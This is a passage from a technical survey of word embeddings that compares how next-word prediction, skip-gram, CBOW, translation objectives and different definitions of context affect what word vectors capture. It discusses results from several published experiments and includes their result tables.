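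Long contexts are a harder problem for the theory. A stretch of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so the training text shows only one possible next word for it. *Coffee* and *tea* would then never follow the same context, so nothing in the table of possible next words would bring their vectors together. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the perfectly symmetric version of this case, all the word vectors end up equally far apart. Real models do learn similar vectors for *coffee* and *tea*, presumably because they compute similar vectors for similar contexts. The theory leaves this out by allowing each context to have any vector.

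## Which kinds of word knowledge did each objective favour in controlled comparisons?

A network's layers leave its input vectors so much freedom that theory alone can't settle what next-word training puts into them. Three experiments published between 2013 and 2015 compared vectors from different models. In the first, vectors from next-word models did far worse than skip-gram's on analogies about facts, and somewhat worse on analogies about grammar. The other two suggest that much of this difference came from the networks around the vectors. But neither of these two included a model that predicts the next word of ordinary English text from the words before it, so they are weaker evidence about next-word prediction than they look.

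### Next-word models against word2vec

Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) introduced CBOW and skip-gram in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. They trained both methods and a feedforward next-word model like Bengio's on 320 million words. They compared these with a recurrent next-word model that had already trained for about eight weeks on the same text. All the vectors had 640 entries.

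The test was a new set of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic analogy questions, plus the older, purely syntactic MSR set. An answer was correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one, so synonyms counted as errors.

| Model | Words used for each prediction | Semantic | Syntactic | MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent next-word model | The preceding words | 9% | 36% | 35% |
| Feedforward next-word model | The 8 preceding words | 23% | 53% | 47% |
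| CBOW | 4 words on each side | 24% | 64% | 61% |
| Skip-gram | One word, up to 10 positions away | 55% | 59% | 56% |

The two nearby-word models, CBOW and skip-gram, beat both next-word models on syntactic questions. Semantic scores don't group by objective. The two next-word models differ by 14 points and the two nearby-word models by 31, but the feedforward next-word model and CBOW differ by only one.

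Mikolov and colleagues were not surprised that the recurrent model did worst, because its word vectors go directly into a nonlinear hidden layer, whereas the feedforward model has another weight matrix in between. They didn't test this explanation.

Skip-gram's semantic lead could come partly from its wider window. Four of the five kinds of semantic question are about places: common capitals, all capitals, currencies, and American cities and their states. *Athens* and *Greece* can easily appear eight words apart in a sentence, which is within skip-gram's window but outside CBOW's.

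The lead also shrank in a larger run on 6 billion words of news with 1,000 entries per vector, where skip-gram scored 66% on semantic questions and CBOW 57%. A feedforward next-word model trained on the same text had only 100 entries per vector, because longer vectors would have taken too long to train. It still scored 64.5% on syntactic questions, almost the same as skip-gram's 65.1%. Its semantic score rose from 13% with 20 entries to 28% with 50 and 34% with 100, so longer vectors would probably have brought it closer to skip-gram's 66%.

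A next-word model can also predict words well without having good word vectors. Another test in the paper used 1,040 sentences, each with one word missing and five options for filling the gap. Skip-gram chose correctly 48.0% of the time. The best earlier result, from a combination of recurrent models, was 55.4%, and combining their scores with skip-gram's raised it to 58.9%. The recurrent models evidently learned a lot about how words are used, some of it different from what skip-gram learned. An analogy test on their input vectors can miss what the rest of the network contributes.

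### Seven models with the same target

In *How to Generate a Good Word Embedding?*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2015) removed several of these confounds. They trained seven models on the same 2.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 entries per vector and the same window size. The six neural models shared most of their code, and all used negative sampling with five random words.

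All six models also learned from the word in the centre of a window and the words on both sides of it. This includes NNLM, which has Bengio's architecture but also uses the words after the target word. Its results therefore show the effect of a hidden layer, but not the effect of predicting from left to right.

The first five models in this table differ only in how they turn the surrounding words into a prediction. The researchers designed "Order" as an intermediate between CBOW and the older networks. LBL is the log-bilinear model.

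| Model | Treatment of the surrounding words | Syntactic analogies | Semantic analogies | TOEFL | Part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | One word at a time | 51.78% | 44.80% | 76.25% | 96.57% |
| CBOW | Average | 55.83% | 44.43% | 77.50% | 96.63% |
| Order | Joined end to end | 55.57% | 36.38% | 77.50% | 96.76% |
| LBL | Joined, then a linear hidden layer | 45.74% | 29.12% | 75.00% | 96.77% |
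| NNLM | Joined, then a nonlinear hidden layer | 41.41% | 23.51% | 71.25% | 96.73% |
| C&W | Scored together with the centre word | 3.13% | 2.20% | 47.50% | 96.66% |
| GloVe | Co-occurrence counts | 40.00% | 27.92% | 77.50% | 96.42% |
| Random vectors | None | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.00% | 95.41% |

The semantic score falls with each change from CBOW to NNLM. It drops 8 points when word order is kept, another 7 when a linear hidden layer is added and another 6 when that layer is made nonlinear. The syntactic score holds up when word order is kept but falls by 14 points over the other two changes. The models all predict the same words from the same windows, so architecture alone can roughly halve the semantic score. That is a good reason not to attribute all of the feedforward model's poor results in 2013 to the next-word objective.

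This fits the previous section's argument that hidden layers leave the input vectors less constrained. CBOW has no hidden layer, so any regular pattern it needs must be in its word vectors.

More complex models may also need more text. The Order model was not close to the best score on any of the four tests of meaning (the two analogy sets, TOEFL and WordSim-353) when trained on 10 million tokens, but it was close on three of them when trained on 2.8 billion. Lai and colleagues suggest that LBL and NNLM might overtake the simple models on even larger corpora. Their results give little evidence of this for NNLM, which was not close to the best score on any of the four tests at any corpus size.

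On part-of-speech tagging, all seven models score between 96.4% and 96.8%. C&W, which fails the analogy tests almost completely, scores higher than skip-gram, CBOW and GloVe. The four models that keep word order take the top four places, although the gaps are too small to mean much.

However, the tagger uses the vectors only as a starting point and keeps adjusting them during its own training, which is why even random vectors reach 95.4%. Near-equal scores therefore don't prove that the vectors contain equal amounts of grammatical information. A fairer comparison kept the vectors fixed while a classifier sorted film reviews using a weighted average of each review's word vectors. It got 73.3% right with C&W, 74.9% with skip-gram and 64.4% with random vectors. C&W's vectors clearly contain a lot of information, but not in the form that analogy questions require.

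### Why *Monday* is near *Thursday* in one model and *8:30* in another

C&W is the Collobert–Weston model. It takes the centre word $w$ and its context $c$ as a single input and computes one score, $s(w,c)$. In the original version, training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\;1-s(w,c)+s(w',c)\big)$$

where $w'$ is a random replacement for the centre word. The loss is zero once the real window scores at least 1 more than the altered one. The model never has to pick a word from the vocabulary, so it has only input vectors.

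Lai and colleagues found that the five nearest neighbours of *Monday* in CBOW are all days of the week. In C&W they are *8:30*, *12:50*, *1PM*, *4:15* and *mid-afternoon*. The CBOW neighbours could replace *Monday* in a sentence, while the C&W ones tend to appear beside it.

Their explanation starts with words that help to predict the same target. Suppose *night* is the centre word in both "on Monday night the" and "on Thursday night the". CBOW pulls the input vectors of *Monday* and *Thursday* towards the output vector of *night*. It also pulls them towards the output vectors of *morning*, *last* and every other word that goes with both days, so the two days' input vectors end up close together.

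C&W has no output vectors to serve as shared destinations. The hidden layer also has to do all the work of matching a word to its context. To see this, suppose the score was simply a sum of one part for the word and one for the context, $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{w}+\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{c}$. Then

$$s(w,c)-s(w',c)=\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{w}'$$

Without the nonlinear step, the context cancels out, so the model could learn which words are common but not which words fit which contexts. With that step, the model can use the context, but it can do so in many ways without giving *Monday* and *Thursday* similar vectors.

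This explains why the weekdays are missing better than it explains why times of day took their place. The contrast is also less sharp for the other two words in the published list. C&W's neighbours for *commonly* include *have* and *are*, but also *often* and *generally*, which could replace *commonly* in a sentence. For *reddish*, the neighbours in both models are mostly other colours.

The neighbours that Hill and colleagues list in the translation study even suggest the opposite. Their Collobert–Weston vectors put *Britain* near *Luxembourg*, *Belgium* and *Madrid*, while skip-gram put it near *Northern*, *Great* and *Ireland*. Extra training may explain this. Collobert and Weston's own published neighbours were also words that could replace each other, which Lai and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. Hill's team describe the model as one that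 predicts the last word of a sequence, so readers could easily mistake its scores for evidence about next-word prediction.

### Translation as a different objective

A translation model trains English word vectors to help predict French words instead of English ones. An encoder processes an English sentence through its word vectors, and a decoder generates the French sentence one word at a time. Training passes the errors in the French words back through the network to adjust the English vectors.

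Hill and colleagues took the English vectors from two such models. One compresses the whole English sentence into a single vector, while the other has an attention mechanism that lets the decoder focus on different parts of the sentence as it generates output. They trained skip-gram and GloVe on the English half of the same sentence pairs for the same number of passes.

The journal version, *The representational geometry of word meanings acquired by neural machine translation models* (Hill, Cho and colleagues, 2017), added two bilingual methods that don't translate. BiCVM adds up the word vectors in each sentence and trains the sums for an English sentence and its translation to match. The other method, marked FD in the table, trains vectors on each language separately and then projects them into a common space. The paper also reports separate results for the 333 SimLex-999 pairs that people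 most strongly associate, where a model has to ignore association to do well.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 | 333 most associated pairs | TOEFL | WordSim-353 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.29 | 0.18 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.18 | 78% | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Collobert–Weston | 0.28 | 0.07 | 64% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| BiCVM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 87% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FD | 0.39 | 0.24 | 84% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
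| Translation, single vector | 0.52 | 0.49 | 93% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Translation, attention | 0.49 | 0.45 | 93% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The translation vectors capture similarity best. Their nearest neighbours for *teacher* are words like *professor* and *instructor*, while GloVe's are *student*, *pupil* and *university*.

Hill and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that vectors trained on one language lean towards relatedness. GloVe beats the translation vectors on MEN, but skip-gram loses to them on both relatedness lists.

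Skip-gram's scores in Hill's comparison also look too low. In Levy and colleagues' 2015 comparison, tuned skip-gram vectors trained on more text scored 0.43 on SimLex-999 and 0.77 on MEN. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, lists SimLex-999 scores of 0.44 for word2vec and 0.48 for LexVec. The best translation score is 0.04 to 0.09 above these SimLex-999 scores, instead of 0.23. Hill's team checked whether more text would close the gap, using up to 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia, and found that the single-language vectors levelled off well below the translation ones. But the team didn't tune the settings as Levy and colleagues did.

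The translation vectors from the attention model scored 73% on syntactic analogies but only 10% on semantic ones. Hill and colleagues point out that a model can't write correct French without information about tense and parts of speech. The low semantic score fits the earlier results for networks with hidden layers, so the translation objective may not have caused it.

### Do shared translations explain the similarity?

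Hill and colleagues propose that the encoder learns similarity from words that share a translation. French uses *gagner* for both *win* and *earn*. An encoder with limited capacity has to map both English words to the same French word, and giving them similar vectors uses the least capacity. Synonyms often share a translation and antonyms almost never do, so translation provides a signal of similarity that text in one language does not.

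Changing the target language provides a neat test. If the explanation is right, the neighbours of an English word should depend on the language the model translates into. This does happen:

| English word | Neighbours when translating into French | Neighbours when translating into German |
|---|---|---|
| *earned* | *gained*, *won*, *acquired* | *gained*, *deserved*, *accumulated* |
| *castle* | *chateau*, *palace*, *fortress* | *chateau*, *palace*, *padlock* |

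German has separate verbs for winning and earning, but *Schloss* means both a castle and a padlock. It is hard to see why else *padlock* would be near *castle*, so shared translations must affect the vectors.

It is less certain whether shared translations account for the high similarity scores. In the striking examples, the mechanism does harm by bringing together unrelated words such as "castle" and "padlock". The paper argues that such cases are rare and that most words with a shared translation are similar, but it gives no counts. A direct test would compare English pairs that share a translation with equally similar pairs that don't, to see whether only the first kind moved closer together.

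BiCVM, one of the two bilingual controls, learned from the same sentence pairs as the translation models and scored 0.34 on the strongly associated pairs, about halfway between skip-gram's 0.18 and the translation models' 0.49 and 0.45. So bilingual text seems to help even without a translation model. But BiCVM ignores word order and has no recurrent network, so the remaining gap could come from the architecture as well as the objective. The experiment did not include a recurrent network trained on only the English half of the same data, which would help separate the effects of architecture and objective.

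The explanation should hold best for separating antonyms from synonyms, but the results there are mixed. The team's synonym–antonym classifier was right 79% of the time with the single-vector model, 74% with the attention model and 75% with the Collobert–Weston vectors. Translation may therefore mainly have given the information about opposites more weight in cosine similarity.

The effect isn't specific to French. The attention models for the two languages scored 0.50 and 0.49 on SimLex-999, although the German model trained on 91 million words, about a quarter as many as the French one.

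### Token embeddings in recent language models

In 2014, Hill and colleagues suggested that models trained on one language capture similarity poorly even when their input preserves exact word order. Their evidence was the Collobert–Weston model. Large next-word models now offer a better test of this.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, examined the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, another open language model. They compared distances between input embeddings with human ratings from the two halves of WordSim-353, one for similarity and one for relatedness:

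| Vectors | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B input embeddings | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| GloVe | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Pythia's embeddings capture similarity about as well as GloVe's but relatedness much less well. For example, they place *coffee* and *cup* less close together. Next-word training on ordinary text, without translation, can therefore produce vectors that strongly favour similarity over relatedness.

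One possible reason, based on the theory in the previous section, is that *coffee* and *cup* often occur together, but different words follow each. Pythia and GloVe also differ in training text, vector length, architecture and definition of context, any of which could contribute.

Pythia's correlation with the SimLex-999 word-similarity ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps, and OLMo showed much the same pattern. The output embeddings gave similar results.

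Both kinds of vector do well at sorting words into broad categories, and none of the training objectives seems to favour this kind of knowledge. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 words that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The study grouped the words automatically by their vectors and scored the agreement with the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The input embeddings of more than 40 language models averaged about 0.45. The models' layers raised this average to about 0.55 at best, and word2vec and GloVe came close to that without any layers.

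Some recent comparisons test vectors other than a language model's input embeddings. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) found that GloVe answered 35% of a set of analogies correctly, against 14% for Llama 2 and 5% for Llama 3. They took the Llama vectors from the last layer after the model had read a single word. That layer's output is used to predict the next word, so the result doesn't show that the input embeddings are bad at analogies.

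Many models are not usually given single words without context. Ranjan tested models built to represent whole sentences, and voyage-3 had a correlation of −0.07 with SimLex-999 when given bare words. Adding the phrase "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word raised the correlation to 0.59. The best model in that study reached 0.69, well above any of the classic word vectors, but these systems have training beyond plain next-word prediction. *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025) reports a similar problem with analogies. Vectors from one multilingual model scored below 2% when the model processed each word alone, while vectors extracted by a better method from Hungarian BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, nearly matched ordinary word vectors.

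### Which differences recur

The most consistent result is that models with hidden layers did worse on semantic analogies than on syntactic ones, and worse than skip-gram on the semantic ones. This was true of the recurrent and feedforward next-word models, the centre-word NNLM and the translation models. These models had different objectives, so their network architecture is a more likely common cause.

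Skip-gram's 31-point lead over CBOW on semantic questions in the smaller 2013 comparison does not recur. The lead was 9 points in the larger 2013 comparison, and less than half a point when Lai and colleagues gave both methods the same window and let them train until they stopped improving. CBOW's advantage on syntactic questions is small and not entirely reliable. CBOW led by 4 or 5 points in those three comparisons, but skip-gram led by 3 points when the vectors had 300 entries and were trained on 783 million words of news.

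The choice of text can matter as much as the choice of model. Lai and colleagues trained CBOW on 1.2 billion tokens of the *New York Times* and on 1.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia. On semantic analogies, the newspaper vectors got only 52% of the Wikipedia vectors' score, about the same loss as switching from skip-gram to NNLM. Even 100 million tokens of Wikipedia gave better semantic results than the whole newspaper corpus, presumably because an encyclopedia contains more about capitals and currencies. The two full corpora gave almost equal results on syntactic analogies, where the amount of text mattered rather than its source, since grammar is much the same in both.

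Vector length has a large effect too. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, compared the original 2014 GloVe vectors with new ones trained on more recent text. Among the original vectors, going from 50 to 300 entries on the same corpus changed the scores as follows:

| Test | 50 entries | 300 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 46.2% | 71.7% |
| MSR analogies | 35.5% | 61.4% |
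| SimLex-999 | 0.265 | 0.371 |
| MEN | 0.652 | 0.737 |

The rise of about 25 points on the 2013 Google analogies is larger than many of the gaps between models, so comparing published vectors of different lengths is nearly useless for judging objectives.

Training on more text doesn't always improve similarity scores. The new 300-entry vectors scored 0.338 on SimLex-999 when trained on 11.9 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news, but 0.270 when trained on 220 billion tokens of mostly web pages and Reddit posts. On the MSR analogies, the vectors trained on the larger corpus did slightly better, at 62.3% against 59.4%.

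Changes of this size could hide or create a modest preference for similarity. But they are smaller than the 0.20 by which the best translation vectors beat GloVe on the same sentences, and they wouldn't obviously explain why Pythia's embeddings lose so much information about relatedness while keeping information about similarity. The preference for similarity is the best candidate for a real effect of what a model has to predict. Of the three early experiments, only the 2013 study included left-to-right prediction, and it changed the context and the architecture along with the objective.

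## How much depends on what counts as context?

Pythia's input embeddings strongly favour similarity over relatedness, but next-word prediction may not be the reason. Skip-gram can produce much the same pattern when its contexts are narrow or grammatical. With the same learning rule but wide contexts, it favours relatedness.

### Occurring together and replacing each other

Linguists distinguish two relations between words, a distinction Sahlgren traces to Ferdinand de Saussure in *The distributional hypothesis*. Words have a syntagmatic relation if they occur together, and a paradigmatic relation if one can replace the other. In "she adores green paint", *green* and *paint* have a syntagmatic relation, while *green* and *blue* have a paradigmatic one because *blue* could replace *green*.

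These mostly match relatedness and similarity, except that antonyms have a paradigmatic relation without being similar.

Syntagmatic relations come from first-order co-occurrence and paradigmatic ones from second-order co-occurrence. With documents as columns, words get similar rows by occurring together. If each cell is 1 when the word occurs in the document and 0 when it doesn't, the cosine of two rows is

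$$\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of documents that contain both words, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers that contain each one. In a word-by-word table, the dot product is $\sum_c N_{ic}N_{jc}$, which depends on shared neighbours instead.

Sahlgren built both kinds of table from 10 million words of high-school texts. With 150-word sections as columns, the neighbours of *knife* included *Noni* and *Nimuk*, a boy and his dog in a story about a knife. With a window of two words on each side, they included *spoon*, which was also on the first list because the two words also appear together.

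Sahlgren concludes that each kind of table captures one kind of relation. Lapesa, Evert and Schulte im Walde (2014), in *Contrasting Syntagmatic and Paradigmatic Relations*, disagree. They tested 537,600 combinations of settings, all with word-by-word tables, on choosing which of two words was related to a third. A single combination got over 91% right for every kind of relation, including synonyms, antonyms, phrases such as *help wanted* and events such as *trial* and *judge*. The task is fairly easy, though, because it only requires telling a related word from an unrelated one. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the vectors distinguish the two kinds of relation from each other.

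### Why wide windows bring in the topic

A word-by-word table can capture syntagmatic relations because words that occur together also share neighbours. *Coffee* and *cup* are three positions apart in "she drank coffee from a cup". With a window of one word on each side, each has two neighbours and they share none. With a window of two, they share two of their four neighbours, *from* and *a*. With a window of ten, in a longer text, they share 16 of 20.

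With a wide window, the words in a passage about coffee all get similar rows, whatever their part of speech. With a window of one word, two words get similar rows only if the same words appear right next to them, and which words can appear there depends largely on grammar.

In *Tailoring Continuous Word Representations for Dependency Parsing*, Bansal, Gimpel and Livescu (2014) measured the effect of context size by training skip-gram on 43 million words with four window sizes. They sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters, labelled each cluster with the part of speech that fitted it best, and counted how many words in a set of news articles got the right label.

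| Words on each side | Correct part of speech | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6% | 0.378 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 0.431 |
| 5 | 81.1% | 0.444 |
| 10 | 71.5% | 0.446 |

One cluster from the narrowest window contained *truly*, *wildly*, *politically* and *financially*, while one from the widest contained *takeoff*, *airport*, *carry-on* and *flown*. The contrast would probably be sharper if word2vec used the whole window every time. It instead picks each window size at random from 1 to a maximum $L$, so it uses a neighbour at distance $d$ with probability $(L-d+1)/L$. With a maximum of ten, the window covers an average of 5.5 words on each side.

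Lison and Kutuzov (2017), in *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models*, trained 192 skip-gram models on news text and film subtitles. Narrow windows did best on SimLex-999, as expected. For semantic analogies, the best window was ten words for the subtitles but two for the news. Letting windows run past the end of a sentence raised the subtitle models' average analogy score from 34% to 43%, but lowered their SimLex-999 score from 0.44 to 0.40. Subtitle sentences average only 7.3 words, so windows that stop at the end of a sentence are narrow even when their nominal size is large.

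A wider window also supplies more data, which makes its effects harder to interpret. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* reports that in a corpus of 363 documents, cutting the window from the whole document to five words reduced the number of word pairs from about 80 million to a few million. The SVD vectors became noisier, while skip-gram and CBOW showed no clear trend.

Topical information from a wide window doesn't erase information about which words can replace each other. For uncompressed co-occurrence tables, Lapesa and colleagues found that a window of one word was best for paradigmatic relations (those between words that can replace each other), four for phrases and eight for events. After compression with SVD, the best window for most paradigmatic relations grew to four words. Discarding the 50 or 100 strongest SVD patterns made windows of up to eight words work well. They think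 the strongest patterns represent topic, which otherwise dominates the comparison.

### Grammatical relations as contexts

A window only roughly identifies which words are related. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of two words on each side gives *discovers* the contexts *Australian*, *scientist*, *star* and *with*. It misses *telescope* and includes *Australian*, which describes the scientist.

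Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, defined contexts using a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations in a sentence. In "scientist discovers star with telescope", the contexts of *discovers* are "*scientist* as subject", "*star* as object" and "*telescope* after *with*". With a window, *scientist* and *star* share the context *discovers*, which pulls their vectors together. The parser instead gives *scientist* the context "subject of *discovers*" and *star* the context "object of *discovers*", which skip-gram treats as no more alike than two unrelated words.

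They trained skip-gram with negative sampling on Wikipedia using each kind of context. These are the first three neighbours of some words:

| Word | Window of five | Window of two | Grammatical contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hogwarts* | *Dumbledore*, *hallows*, *half-blood* | *Evernight*, *Sunnydale*, *garderobe* | *Sunnydale*, *Collinwood*, *CalArts* |
| *Florida* | *Gainesville*, *Fla*, *Jacksonville* | *Fla*, *Alabama*, *Gainesville* | *Texas*, *Louisiana*, *Georgia* |
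| *dancing* | *singing*, *dance*, *dances* | *singing*, *dance*, *dances* | *singing*, *rapping*, *breakdancing* |

With the wide window, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* are characters and objects from the Harry Potter books, and those of *Florida* are cities in the state. With grammatical contexts, the neighbours are other schools and other states. Some words change less, such as *Batman*, which is near other superheroes with all three kinds of context. The grammatical neighbours of *Turing* are names such as *Pauling*, *Hotelling* and *Hamming*. Levy and Goldberg suspect that these names share the ending *-ing* because the part-of-speech tagger mistook some of them for verbs.

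To test whether the pattern was general, they took the WordSim-353 pairs that are similar or related but not both, ranked them by cosine similarity under each set of vectors, and checked how well each ranking put the similar pairs first. Grammatical contexts did best, followed by the window of two and then the window of five. A second list of pairs gave much the same result, and the order reversed when the aim was to put the related pairs first.

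The trained context vectors suggest a reason. For *dancing*, the contexts with the highest dot products include being joined to *singing* by a word like *and*. For *Batman*, they include being joined to *Superman* or *Spider-Man*. Since *and* usually joins things of the same kind, the words it joins can often replace each other.

The parsers that identify grammatical contexts learn from sentences that people have annotated by hand, so some of the grammatical knowledge comes from the annotators rather than from the text alone. Vectors trained on these contexts captured similarity better than the window-based ones but did much worse on analogies.

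### Windows, grammar and substitutes

*The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (Melamud, McClosky and colleagues, 2016) compared windows of one, five and ten words with grammatical contexts, using about 10 billion words of text. It also tested another kind of context, words that could replace the target word. For *love* in "I love my job", these might be *quit* with a weight of 0.5, *love* with 0.3, and *hate* and *lost* with 0.1 each. The weights came from a language model based on counts of sequences of up to four words. Skip-gram's objective stayed the same, except that the contribution of each pair of target word and substitute was multiplied by the substitute's weight.

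With a window of ten words, the closest words to *playing* were *played*, *play*, *plays*, *professionally* and *player*. With substitutes as the context, they were *singing*, *rehearsing*, *performing*, *composing* and *running*, all *-ing* forms like *playing*.

On the relatedness half of WordSim-353, the window of ten did best, and scores fell as the window narrowed. Grammatical and substitute contexts scored well below all the windows. On the similarity half and on SimLex-999, grammatical contexts scored highest. On the TOEFL questions, the methods scored nearly the same, except that substitute contexts did worse.

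The differences were smaller and less predictable when the vectors were input to another system. Parsing worked best with grammatical contexts, and substitutes and the window of one also did well there. For finding names in a kind of text that the system had not trained on, the scores out of 100 with 25-entry vectors were:

| Context | Score |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | 79.8 |
| Window of one | 79.3 |
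| Substitutes | 79.0 |
| Window of ten | 78.1 |
| Window of five | 77.4 |
| No word vectors | 71.8 |

Having any vectors at all was worth at least 5.6 points, while the choice of context was worth at most 2.4.

The effect of vector length also depended on the task. Scores on the word-pair tests rose until vectors had about 300 entries, but 50 were sometimes enough for the other systems, and name-finding got worse when vectors were too long. Once longer vectors stopped helping, joining vectors from two kinds of context end to end could still improve results, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

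### Adding word order

Most words occur near *the*, but mainly nouns and adjectives come directly after it. Ordinary skip-gram can't use this difference because it treats all positions in the window alike. A simple fix is to treat each pairing of a word and a position as a separate context, as in the 2019 LexVec experiment. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) writes *the* as "the:+2" when it appears two words to the right of the target word.

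Ling, Dyer and colleagues (2015), in *Two/Too Simple Adaptations of Word2Vec for Syntax Problems*, did something equivalent in structured skip-gram. It has one input vector per word but a separate output matrix for each position $j$:

$$p(c\mid w,j)=\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}^{(j)}}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}'^{(j)}}}$$

In structured skip-gram, the PMI derivation for negative sampling applies to each position separately. In the 2,500-word text, *cup* comes directly after 12 of the 25 occurrences of *coffee* and two words before another 8. With five random words per pair, the ideal dot product for *coffee* and *cup* is 1.57 directly after, 1.16 two words before, and minus infinity at the other positions, where *cup* never appears. Ordinary skip-gram has a single target of 0.69. A next-word model that uses only the preceding word and trains with negative sampling also has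 a target of 1.57, so structured skip-gram contains that model.

Ling and colleagues also changed CBOW to join the surrounding words' vectors end to end, much like the Order model that Lai and colleagues tested, and called the result CWindow. They used the vectors as starting values for systems that label parts of speech or find each word's grammatical parent:

| Vectors | Part of speech, news | Part of speech, tweets | Grammatical parent, news |
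|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 96.13% | 87.54% | 91.52% |
| CWindow | 97.01% | 89.63% | 92.00% |
| Skip-gram | 96.68% | 88.73% | 91.90% |
| Structured skip-gram | 97.05% | 89.79% | 92.24% |

Recording order helped in every case, but by about two points at most. The part-of-speech system already uses the order of the surrounding words, so better starting vectors have less to add. Structured skip-gram also uses every position in the window equally often, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of order.

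### What this explains about next-word prediction

The context in next-word prediction is one-sided, ordered and long. Lison and Kutuzov tested one-sidedness by giving skip-gram only the words to the left or only the words to the right. A vector trained on the words to the right has to predict what comes after its word, as the input vector in a next-word model does. The averages over all their settings were:

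| Window | SimLex-999, subtitles | SimLex-999, news | Analogies, subtitles | Analogies, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0.40 | 0.43 | 35% | 64% |
| Right only | 0.43 | 0.44 | 35% | 65% |
| Both sides | 0.43 | 0.45 | 45% | 68% |

Using only the words to the right as context hardly affects scores on similarity tests, but it lowers accuracy on semantic analogies by 3 to 10 points, probably because a one-sided window has half as many words. In the 2013 comparison, the feedforward next-word model scored 32 points below skip-gram on semantic analogies, so the one-sided window can explain only a small part of that gap.

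One-sided context also doesn't explain why Pythia's embeddings favour similarity, since right-hand windows only match symmetric ones on SimLex-999. A narrow window is a better explanation, even though Pythia's context is long. Skip-gram with a window of ten trains each word's vector to predict words up to ten positions away, so the vector for *coffee* has to reflect what the whole passage is likely to be about. A next-word model can use a long context, but at each position it predicts only the next word. In that respect it is closer to skip-gram with a window of one, which also does relatively badly on relatedness.

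The comparison is imperfect because *coffee* also helps a next-word model predict later words, so the vector for *coffee* should still encode some topical information. A direct test would be to train skip-gram on Pythia's training text with only the next word as context. It would also help to vary the context length of a next-word model, as later experiments on number tokens do.

Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, gives a more general reason to expect similarity. To fill the gap in "On …, the office is open", a model has to give high probability to all the days of the week, which can replace each other. Predicting a word from its context is therefore a way of modelling paradigmatic relations. This may well be right, but it applies equally to CBOW, so it can't explain a difference between CBOW and next-word prediction.

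Mickus also measured how much word order helps prediction itself. Two small attention networks learned to guess a missing word from the rest of its sentence, one with information about positions and one without. On Wikipedia, they compared with CBOW as follows:

| Model | Correct word | Top ten guesses with a suitable part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, with positions | 39.7% | 80.5% |
| Attention, without positions | 19.3% | 68.8% |
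| CBOW | 3.3% | 71.6% |

The network was twice as accurate when it was given word order. CBOW's predictions were grammatically about as good as those of the network without positions, but it predicted the right word far less often. Mickus cautions that CBOW isn't directly comparable with the other two. Because the scores measure predictions, they also don't show how much of the difference carries over to the word vectors.

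Skip-gram can therefore use a context that is one-sided, narrow or ordered, but it can't combine the words of a long context as a next-word network can. Even structured skip-gram predicts from one word at a time, so its objective still reduces to tables of word pairs. Treating a whole stretch of text as a single context wouldn't help, because long stretches almost never recur. A next-word network can compute similar vectors for similar stretches, which skip-gram can't do however context is defined.

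## Where does a language model keep what it knows about a word?

A next-word network can store information about a word in its input matrix, its output matrix or the layers between them. Claims about "the embeddings" of a language model are usually based on only one of these, most often the input matrix. But output vectors tend to match human ratings of related words more closely, and a model can learn to predict text fairly well even if its input vectors carry no meaning and never change. When a model uses the same matrix for input and output, that matrix ends up more like an output matrix than an input matrix.

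### Two sets of vectors from one model

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2020), in *Analysing Word Representation in the Input and Output Layers*, took the input and output vectors from a published next-word model with two LSTM layers, which are recurrent layers designed to retain information for longer. The model had been trained on a billion words of news. They trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText on the same text. FastText is a version of skip-gram that builds each word's vector from fragments of its spelling.

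| Vectors | WordSim similarity | SimLex-999 | WordSim relatedness | MEN | Rare Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.759 | 0.400 | 0.555 | 0.725 | 0.637 |
| GloVe | 0.680 | 0.352 | 0.475 | 0.727 | 0.530 |
| FastText | 0.782 | 0.391 | 0.585 | 0.742 | 0.647 |
| Language model, input | 0.734 | 0.420 | 0.361 | 0.640 | 0.694 |
| Language model, output | 0.771 | 0.417 | 0.543 | 0.677 | 0.541 |

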